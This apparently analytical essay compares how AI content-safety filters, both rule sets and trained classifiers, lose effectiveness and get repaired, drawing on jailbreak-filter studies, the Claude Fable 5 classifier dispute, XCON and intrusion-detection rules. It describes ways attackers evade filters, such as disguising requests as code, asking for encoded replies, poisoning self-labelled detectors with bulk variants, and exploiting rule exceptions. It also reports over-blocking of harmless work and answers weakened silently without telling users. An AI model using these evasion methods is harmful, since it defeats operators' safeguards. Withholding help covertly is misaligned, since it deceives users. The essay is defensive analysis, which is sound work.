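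In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested filters on both prompts and replies and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every kind of attack they tried. Their detection rates for replies count all attempts, including those where the model refused and the filter had nothing to catch, so the results from weakly protected models are the most informative. The table shows how often Llama Guard flagged the prompts and the replies when the guarded model was Mistral 7B.

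| Attack | Attack success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 98% | 67% | 81% |
| Rewording by another model | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Branching search over rewordings | 98% | 87% | 69% |
| Prompts adapted to the target model | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Request disguised as program code | 42% | 43% | 74% |

The last row fits the argument, because disguising the request as code hid the request from the prompt check much better than it hid the answer from the output check. Llama Guard flagged more than the 42% of these replies that counted as successful attacks, so some of the flags were probably false alarms or partial answers. In the other rows, the output check's detection rate varied at least as much as the prompt check's. It ranged from 69% to 99%, which should not happen if harmful replies look alike.

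Chang and colleagues' results are less favourable to output checks. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers and got past their system's prompt check, its output check caught only 15.9%. Llama Guard 4's output check caught 13.7% of those that its own prompt check had missed. These attacks may have been unusually hard to catch, since each had already got past one check. Still, their system's method of comparing replies with about 900 stored ones evidently missed most of them.

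Attackers can also get the model to disguise its reply. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and public authorities, warns that users can get past an output filter by asking for an encoded answer. Disguised replies also defeated Anthropic's output-only classifiers. More capable models will probably be able to disguise their answers in more ways without making them worse.

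Other replies need no disguise, because they are harmful only in view of the request. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) presents a defence that asks the model to repeat its own reply and treats a refusal to do so as a warning sign. It misses a fake product review, which reads like any other review. If a share p of successful jailbreaks produce innocent-looking replies, and the filter catches a share a of the rest, its overall catch rate is

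(1 − p) · a.

A filter with a = 95% catches 95% of successful jailbreaks when p is zero, but only 66.5% if attackers raise p to 30%. A change in attacks can weaken an output filter even if the filter still recognises openly harmful text just as well. The operator could add a separate prompt check, but that would add false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a share b of harmless exchanges, independently of the other, the two together flag 2b − b², almost twice the share that one check flags when b is small.

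## How fast filters go out of date and how long repairs take

A filter can become less effective even if nobody changes it, because attackers change what they send. To measure how quickly this happens, researchers need dated attacks. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted reusable prompt templates and voted on them. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and used them to simulate which templates people would have tried each day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes.

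### Decay and weekly retraining

A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed more jailbreaks over the next nine months. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% (one jailbreak in 500) to 5.5% (about one in 18).

The researchers also tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels. They used the current version to label the week's prompts, added these to the training data as if every label were correct, and trained the next version on the enlarged dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with the correct label for every prompt did no better.

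The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. In any given week, most still resembled ones the detector knew, so it labelled slightly altered versions correctly, and training on those labels prepared it for the next small change. But if it labelled a completely new jailbreak harmless, that mistake would also go into the training data and could make the detector worse at catching later jailbreaks.

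Self-labelling also needs a good start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

A detector that started with one week of labelled data and retrained only once a month on its own labels caught 95.6%, almost the same as one that never retrained.

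These conditions were fairly easy for the detector, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about it or don't try to get around it. An attacker who did know could try variants until one passed and then send it in bulk, and the detector would learn to treat every copy as harmless. About three-quarters of the jailbreaks also came from 76 templates, so the detector repeatedly received old templates with new requests attached. The adaptive attacker that Qi and colleagues built needed fewer than three tries on average to beat an unchanged guard. The nine-month decay shows how fast publicly shared jailbreaks changed in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how long a filter can withstand someone trying to beat it.

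Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for attacks unlike anything in the training data. It checks only prompts that have already produced a harmful reply. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request, and the monitor combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If a test model's replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

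The monitor detects a jailbreak by its effect, so the wording matters less. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attack methods that were not in their data. It caught 51% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies with one method and 79% with the other, while the weekly retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. However, the monitor needs an attack to succeed first, and it flags 1% of harmless prompts. The researchers suggest using it to alert analysts, who can then add examples to the detector's training data.

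### Repairs to a filter in daily use

Ming and colleagues timed repairs to Sangfor's commercial guard, which their automated retraining system has maintained since April 2026. Over about two months, Sangfor identified 15 new threats the guard needed to learn, and the system dealt with 14. The exception was an attack in languages with little training data. The models that write the system's training examples are also weak in those languages, and after the system failed twice, Sangfor's security team took over.

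A typical repair took about 16 hours:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| People confirm the threat and collect examples | 2 |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | 5 |
| The system checks the examples and selects from them | 3 |
| The system trains the new guard | 6 |

Two of the six repairs that the researchers describe in detail needed an extra round of training and took about 24 hours in total. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four threats a month. Ming and colleagues say that the new system takes roughly a fifth of the time. Depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared, it takes between about a fifth (16 hours against 90) and three-fifths (24 hours against 40) of the time.

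The old guard missed harmful requests for some threats and flagged harmless ones for others. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, and the repair raised this to 99%. Among prompts using one role-play disguise, it already caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. There the repair mainly cut false alarms, to 1.7%.

Each repair trains a new guard on all the examples kept so far. The system releases the guard only if its F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Between the first and last versions, F1 fell on only one of six public benchmarks, by 0.2 points. F1 on that benchmark had dropped four points after the gambling repair and later regained most of them, so comparing only the first and last versions can miss damage from a single repair.

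The 16 hours don't include the time before somebody confirms the threat or the release review that a new guard has to pass. For harmful topics that nobody has named yet, the system looks for conversations far from its training data and alerts staff only when 30 or more of them form a cluster. Attackers may have been getting through for weeks by then. Ming and colleagues write that the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and clear the release review.

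### The five stages of a repair

A repair has five stages:

1. **Noticing.** Somebody discovers that the filter is letting harmful content through or blocking harmless content.
2. **Diagnosing.** The operator works out what the errors have in common and which part of the system caused them.
3. **Changing.** The operator edits a rule or policy, or prepares new examples and retrains a classifier.
4. **Testing.** The operator tries the repair on old attacks, altered versions of the new one and plenty of harmless text.
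5. **Releasing.** Somebody approves the new version and puts it into service.

An editable rule is faster to repair than a trained classifier mainly because editing takes less time than retraining. Suppose that, for either filter, noticing and diagnosing a new attack takes 10 days and testing and releasing the fix takes 2. Suppose also that editing the rule takes 0.1 days, while retraining the classifier takes 3.

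| Days spent on | Edited rule | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and diagnosing | 10 | 10 |
| Changing | 0.1 | 3 |
| Testing and releasing | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12.1 | 15 |

The edit is 30 times faster than retraining, but the whole repair is only about 19% shorter. In general, if n is the time for noticing and diagnosing, r the time for testing and releasing, e the time for an edit and c the time for retraining, the edit shortens the repair by

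(c − e) / (n + c + r).

Halving n in this example would save five days, more than replacing retraining with an instant edit would. OpenAI's statement that it can edit policies faster than it can retrain a classifier concerns only c and e.

Editing a rule instead of retraining the classifier saves a larger share of the repair time when n is small. After a policy change, n is zero because the operator has nothing to notice or diagnose. The edited rule is then ready in 2.1 days and the retrained classifier in 5, a 58% reduction. The reduction is about the same when a researcher privately reports an attack with a full description.

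The example also assumes that both repairs work the first time. Suppose a share q of edits are too narrow, so attackers find a variant and the operator must repeat all five stages, with the same chance of failure each time. The expected total is then 12.1 / (1 − q) days. At q = 19% this reaches 15 days, and editing loses its advantage over retraining if retraining always works the first time. Retraining can fail too, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that narrow edits fail more often.

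Since noticing a new attack can take so long, operators have reason to invest in detecting attacks sooner. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying. Claude records the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and a one-sentence reason. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

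On the model Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. The team reports that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. It gives no figures for how much sooner Anthropic now notices an attack.

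### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of repairs to the classifiers around Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, released to a small group of partners on the same day, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

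Some of that caution was a deliberate safety margin, which means blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A low threshold is one way to create such a margin. Suppose a classifier gives an openly harmful request a score of 0.95, and disguising the request lowers its score to 0.65. A threshold of 0.8 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would block it along with a harmless debugging request that scores 0.6.

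Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier was much larger than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | writing ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing | block, although professionals need it |
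| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | debugging | allow, with some false alarms |

Because of the margin, a successful jailbreak does not always produce harmful help. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of harmful help, and a universal one gets many kinds.

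Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in a few hours that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the trade publication SC Media. After about two days, it had extended the method to some multi-step actions, but not to entire long tasks. The institute warned that its short test did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others.

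Anthropic had been weakening some answers about developing advanced language models without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made these interventions visible as ordinary fallbacks, the software developer Simon Willison reported. This was the first change after the launch, and it did not affect which content was blocked.

### The June bypass and the retrained classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

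The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, and announced it on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong,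 according to Anthropic. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the 99% figure to Anthropic.

In RapidResponseBench's terms, that figure measures how well the repaired classifier handles the reported attack, but not altered versions of it.

### Whether the technique was a jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her for an opinion. She describes the method in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

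Moussouris argues that this was a normal defensive request, not a bypass, because people who maintain software need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She predicted that trying to remove this ability would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to the news site CyberScoop, and Senator Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive.

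Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and disputes that it justified a recall. By 30 June the company was calling it a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic, so the argument for the controls is harder to assess than the argument against them.

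Much of the disagreement is about which content was forbidden. If Fable 5 was not supposed to find these flaws, the researchers had discovered a new way to get forbidden content, which is an attack change. If fixing such code was allowed, the classifier had correctly let the request through, and retraining it to block the request amounted to a policy change. The safety margin blurs this distinction because it blocks requests that Anthropic doesn't object to in themselves.

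Moussouris was right about at least part of the problem, since Anthropic itself reported more false alarms. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and points out that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. Neither she nor Anthropic measured how much work the additional fallbacks disrupted.

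### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
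- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the weakness will take a long time to repair, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

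A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the June technique would also have offered little or no capability gain and might have rated CJS-0. Anthropic's critics could object that the company helped design the scale after the dispute, and the scale does favour its argument that the finding was minor. But comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to decide how urgent a repair is. Rushing to block a technique of no value to attackers may achieve little and still annoy many users.

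The scale is also meant to speed up the most urgent repairs, and Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It has opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. At launch, it required Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days to investigate attacks. In September, it let eligible business customers use the model with no data retention while it prepared a system that stores the data in their own cloud. The reporting programme, monitoring team and data retention shorten the time it takes to notice and diagnose an attack, whatever kind of filter needs repair.

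### Fewer false alarms from August to November

At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes the repair. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules they use to generate its training data, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use content.

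Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The company still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which could help someone make a weapon. It does not report miss rates from before and after the change, so we don't know how many more harmful requests the filter now misses, if any.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with new cybersecurity safeguards. It expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. In the same announcement, Anthropic also described the 60% as a reduction in false positives, which is a slightly different measure. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocked exploit development and penetration testing.

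A policy change can account for a large part of such a figure. Suppose 40 out of 100 interventions were for vulnerability searches. Allowing those searches would remove all 40 without making the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A better classifier would then have to remove only 20 more for a 60% reduction. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual split.

Commercial pressure probably contributed to both changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

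However, Anthropic says in its technical report on Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more often than those for the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

The reductions continued with Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, the number of blocked requests fell by 55%, and according to Anthropic the protection is no weaker than the previous model's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The 55% can't be combined with September's 60%, which is based on interventions per Claude Code session.

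### Speed and side effects in the Fable 5 case

Anthropic delivered the urgent June repair within 18 days of the export controls. In that time it also examined the report, tested other models and worked with the government, so retraining alone took less time, perhaps much less. The repair clearly did not take months, which is the long-standing objection to trained classifiers. But 18 days is a long time for an attack to keep working, and Anthropic avoided that exposure only because nobody could use the model.

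The urgent repair made the filter block more harmless requests. Anthropic announced the 60% reduction nine weeks later, and achieved it partly by allowing vulnerability searches, the activity at the centre of the June dispute. Blocking one reported technique was much quicker than working out which similar requests to permit.

The August repair fits less well with the claim that written rules are quick to change. Anthropic had a written, editable constitution, but the repair, which included revising it, still took several weeks. The company gives no separate times for writing, consulting experts, retraining and testing, so it is unclear how much time a filter that read the constitution directly would have saved. Such a filter would not have needed retraining, but someone would still have had to decide which biology questions were safe.

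Nobody tried to repair Fable 5 with a different kind of filter, so the case can't show which kind is faster to repair. A text pattern would have worked poorly against the June technique, because "fix this code" is among the most ordinary requests a programming assistant receives. A model reading a written policy could have received a new instruction the same day. But that instruction would have had to distinguish fixing code from searching it for weaknesses, and the experts disagreed about whether that was possible.

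A fair test would give the same report of a new attack on the same day to two teams, one with an editable policy and one with a classifier. Both teams would have the same limit on false positives. The test would time each stage of the repair, then try altered versions of the attack on both repaired filters. RapidResponseBench comes closest to this, but it doesn't time the stages or include a rewritten policy.

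## The work of maintaining rules and classifiers, and who does it

A filter needs regular maintenance even when nobody has reported a new attack, because products change, users complain about blocked replies, and old rules or training examples stop matching the policy. Editable rules and a trained classifier need similar maintenance, but the people who can do it differ.

| Job | Rule set | Trained classifier |
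|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Read complaints and logs, and look up which rule fired | Read complaints and logs, and generate test attacks |
| Making the change | Write a rule and decide where it goes in the order | Collect or generate examples, label them and retrain |
| Settling conflicts | Decide which rule wins | Decide which label is right when labellers disagree |
| Checking for damage | Run the old and new rules on past traffic | Rerun old tests and reset the threshold |
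| Clearing out | Retire dead rules and outdated exceptions | Relabel or remove examples that no longer fit the policy |

At the bank, the compliance department decides what counts as investment advice. Its staff can write that decision into a plain-English policy themselves, but they need a programmer to write it as a rule in code, or machine-learning engineers to train a classifier to apply it. The programmer and engineers have no authority to decide which customers' questions the bank should refuse.

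The people who write rules also don't always face the problems their rules cause. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025), a study of rules that detect network intrusions, cites interviews in which a security analyst blamed a rule engineer for a noisy rule that the analyst had to deal with. It also cites research showing that security teams often have no routine way to report false alarms to the rule writers. An AI filter's false alarms mostly affect users, who are even further removed from the rule writers.

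In the abstract of a talk for SecWest, a security conference organiser, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes how his team maintains a classifier. The team had almost no real attacks to learn from, so it generated harmful prompts and had an automated judge check their labels. Now that the classifier is in use, AI agents keep inventing attacks to find ones it misses. The team retrains it on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked, and releases a new version only if the catch rate holds up and false positives stay within a set limit. The agents report so many possible failures that sorting the real ones from the mistaken ones has become a job in itself.

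Automation can do much of the rest, as it did at Sangfor, where staff now mainly confirm the threat and collect the first examples during a typical repair.

### When the customer writes the policy

A vendor that sells a finished classifier does most of the upkeep. If the classifier wrongly blocks a reply, the customer can change the threshold or add an exception, but usually has to wait for the vendor to retrain the classifier. When a vendor supplies only an engine, such as NeMo Guardrails or gpt-oss-safeguard, the customer controls the rules and has to write, test and update them.

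Web firewalls have a similar division of labour. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a ready-made collection of rules that firewalls use to spot attacks on websites. According to Core Rule Set's *False Positives and Tuning*, a fresh installation has no information about the services behind it, so genuine requests may match an attack pattern. The site's operator then has to write "exclusions", which switch a rule off entirely or only for certain pages or form fields. Core Rule Set's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021) warns that this "can be a substantial amount of work".

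The amount of work depends on how strict the operator wants to be. The rules come in four levels of strictness. Core Rule Set's *Paranoia Levels* explains that the top level detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. At the higher levels, a new installation can produce thousands of false alarms, according to netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*.

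But central maintainers can remove much of this work. netnea reports that release 3.0 eliminated most of the false positives in the default installation. If 500 customers would each spend four hours on the same false alarm, a fix that takes the vendor 100 hours saves a net 1,900 hours.

AI filters have the same problem, since a vendor's general rules will not suit every customer, but exclusions are harder to write for AI filters. A web request has named fields, so an operator can switch off a rule for the "comments" field and leave it on everywhere else. A chatbot's reply has no such fields, so an exception for one harmless phrase may also let through a harmful reply that contains it.

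The bank knows its own policy best and can write policy changes itself. But it sees only the attacks on its own assistant, while the vendor sees attacks on many customers. If the bank has to write its own rules against new attacks, it will learn about many of them late.

### Why long rule lists get harder to maintain

Each new rule can interact with every rule already on the list. A list of n rules contains

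n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, so 40 rules make 780 pairs and 200 rules make 19,900. The list is five times as long, but it has about 25 times as many pairs. Most of them will never interact. The author of a new rule still has to find the few that do, such as the bank's rule that counts card numbers and its rule that hides their digits.

False alarms also add up as rules accumulate. If each of 200 rules wrongly blocks 0.01% of exchanges, each rule looks harmless when tested alone. Together they wrongly block 2% of exchanges, or 20,000 in a million, if no two rules block the same one. If their errors are independent, the total is about 1.98% (1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰). It stays at 0.01% only if every rule wrongly blocks the same exchanges.

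To be sure that the whole list wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of exchanges, the operator would have to keep the 200 rules to an average of one wrongly blocked exchange in 200,000 each. Measuring such a low rate for a single rule takes a great deal of harmless traffic, so it makes more sense to test the whole list at once. A classifier's operator already tests the classifier as a whole, because a single threshold controls all of its false alarms.

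### XCON and its 6,200 rules

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had to maintain a very long rule list in the 1980s. Its expert system XCON, originally called R1, checked orders for computers, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go. *The Formative Years*, a 1981 account by McDermott, the system's main developer, reports that the first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months to build.

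That version could handle simple orders. By September 1979 it had grown to about 750 rules, so the special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), DEC employee Polit describes maintenance as probably the largest cost of an expert system. The group assigned to maintain DEC's expert system, XCON, did not know its rule language, and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, where the system was developed, to take over. Later, when XCON had 2,500 rules, DEC trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

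*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that DEC's XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language meant to make maintenance easier.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that DEC also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, partly because the product knowledge was too complex for one person. Modules help because fewer pairs of rules can interact. Dividing 200 rules into ten groups of 20, for example, reduces the number of such pairs from 19,900 to 1,900 if rules in different groups cannot affect each other.

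Wright and colleagues built a similar system for AT&T's telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's products. XCON's rules carried out steps, so each rule could change the situation for the next one. The AT&T system mostly described valid products, for example by stating that two kinds of circuit pack had to share seven slots. Its software detected many contradictions automatically, and product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help. The developers found the system easy to maintain.

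They were judging their own system, but their experience suggests that how rules interact matters as well as how many there are. The same approach would be hard to apply to an AI filter because AT&T's language had no way to express negation, and filter policies are full of exceptions such as "unless the customer has completed a risk questionnaire".

XCON is useful evidence about policy changes, because its rules had to change whenever DEC's products did. It is weak evidence about attacks, since nobody was trying to get a bad order past it. It also doesn't show that a classifier would have been easier to maintain, because DEC replaced one rule system with another.

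### Old rules and permanent exceptions

Intrusion detection is a closer comparison because it faces attackers who adapt. Network sensors compare traffic with signatures, which are rules describing malicious activity. Teuwen and colleagues studied a commercial security centre that updated its signatures every day and switched off those that caused too many false alarms. Over about a year, the signatures produced about 30 million alerts on two customers' networks, and the centre reported 42 incidents. That is more than 700,000 alerts per incident, although the count includes alerts from signatures the centre had switched off.

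A minority of the signatures caused most of the alerts, and the vast majority never fired. An unused signature may still be worth keeping, because it may describe an attack that hasn't happened on that network yet. Teuwen and colleagues found that old signatures, as well as recent ones, were important for detecting incidents. The same applies to a filter's rules, so the date a rule last fired is a poor guide to whether it is still needed.

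The signatures that contributed most to detecting incidents matched specific details, such as a known malicious address. Broader signatures, written to catch more variants, created significantly more work for analysts. Narrow rules would probably work less well against jailbreaks, because rewording a prompt takes an attacker less effort than moving to a new internet address.

Maintainers often deal with rules that raise too many false alarms by adding exceptions, and the exceptions tend to stay. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that look for attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions remain in force after three years.

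A noisy rule may prompt somebody to add an exception, which then stops the alerts that might have led somebody to review the exception. Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exception from the only rule that covered a type of attack than from a rule that overlapped with others. An attacker without special access could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on file locations just by choosing the right file name.

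A long-lived exception may still be correct, since the harmless program behind it may still be in use. The study measured how long exceptions lasted, not how many attacks they let through. It identified exceptions automatically, and when one of the researchers checked a sample, he confirmed about 83% of those he could judge.

The bank could easily create the same problem. Suppose it allows number words whenever the reply also contains "helpline", so that its assistant can read out the phone number. An attacker can then ask the assistant to include that word alongside a spelled-out card number. If the bank later closes the helpline, nobody will complain about the exception, so nobody will be reminded to delete it. The bank could give every exception an owner and an expiry date. A classifier team similarly needs to review the harmless examples it has added to stop false alarms, since some may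 become wrong when the policy changes.

An intrusion alert usually goes to an analyst, who can ignore it, but a false alarm from an AI filter immediately blocks the AI's reply to a user. Operators of AI filters are therefore probably under even more pressure to add exceptions quickly.

### Spam filters and free labels

Email providers have already moved from rules to learned classifiers. Early spam filters relied heavily on hand-written rules about words, senders and message headers. Filters that learned from labelled mail became widespread in the early 2000s, and many products combined them with hand-written rules.

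Email users helped maintain spam filters by labelling spam for free whenever they marked a message as junk. Operators of AI filters can't count on the same help, because someone who has jailbroken a chatbot wanted the harmful reply and won't report it. User complaints are therefore a much better source of information about false positives than about false negatives, which is one reason classifier teams have to generate their own attacks.

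Email security also still uses hand-written rules. Sublime Security, a company that protects business email, maintains them against fraud, phishing and malware. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a match usually sends the message to a model or an analyst for another check, so a rule can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to block mail on its own.

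### Hidden costs of a trained model

A classifier's maintenance problems can be harder to see than those of a long list of rules. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems commonly have "massive ongoing maintenance costs". Technical debt is future work that developers create by choosing a quick solution now. The researchers sum up one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", meaning that a change to one part of a model's data or settings can affect its results everywhere else.

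The table applies five of the risks that Sculley and colleagues list to an output filter.

| Risk | How it could affect a filter |
|---|---|
| Entanglement | New examples about gambling change verdicts on harmless card games |
| Hidden feedback loops | The filter's wrong labels end up in its own training data |
| Undeclared consumers | The bank's fraud team starts using the filter's scores, and retraining shifts them without warning |
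| Data dependencies | A vendor updates the model that writes the training examples, and the examples get worse |
| Changes in the outside world | Attackers adopt a disguise that the training data lacks |

Sculley and colleagues do not claim that hand-written rules are cheaper, and several of these risks affect rule sets too. A rule that depends on a trained detector has the detector's problems too. A written policy that a model interprets is similarly vulnerable, because the vendor may update the model. The bank's verdicts could then change even though nobody at the bank had edited the policy. The bank would have to rerun its tests after every model update, much as a classifier team does after retraining.

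### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write rules quickly and cheaply, which weakens the argument that rule sets need too much skilled labour. Bertiger and colleagues tested ADÉ, Sublime Security's system for writing email rules. They hid one human-written rule at a time, gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked it to write a replacement. ADÉ checks the draft's syntax, tests it on past emails and revises it, and then a person reviews the result.

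The researchers report results for 11 rules on about 45,000 emails:

| | Human-written rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 3,345 | 740 |
| False alarms | 66 | 16 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 1.9% | 2.1% |

ADÉ's rules raised fewer false alarms than the human-written rules, mainly because they flagged far fewer emails. About the same share of flags were wrong in both sets. The comparison puts ADÉ at a disadvantage, because it saw only one email for each rule, while the human rule writers could draw on a large collection. In one case, involving emails that impersonated the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ADÉ's rule caught 116 malicious messages and the human-written rule caught 33.

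Running the model cost between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule, not counting the reviewer's time. At that price, a company could afford to have ADÉ write a rule for every new malicious email it receives, and its list of rules would soon become very long.

Experts were much less impressed by the rules in *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write network intrusion signatures and asked ten specialists to judge some of them. The specialists approved of 37.5% of the rules and said more than 70% of the time that they would not deploy the rule as it stood. On average, they rated the effort needed to fix rejected rules at 4.25 out of 5. One said a rule engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before repairing the rule.

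The main complaint was that the rules were too general and would flag normal traffic. Other rules had errors, such as the wrong port or a description that did not match what the rule detected. The rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model now well behind the best available, so current models would probably do considerably better. The sample of specialists was also small, and only four had at least three years of experience.

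Those four rejected the rules more often than the rest, in 11 of 16 judgments. Less experienced participants could spot errors in rules for small networks but had trouble with larger ones. A human check therefore provides much less protection if the reviewer lacks the skill to write the rule. A company that uses a language model because it has no rule experts may also have nobody who can review the model's work properly.

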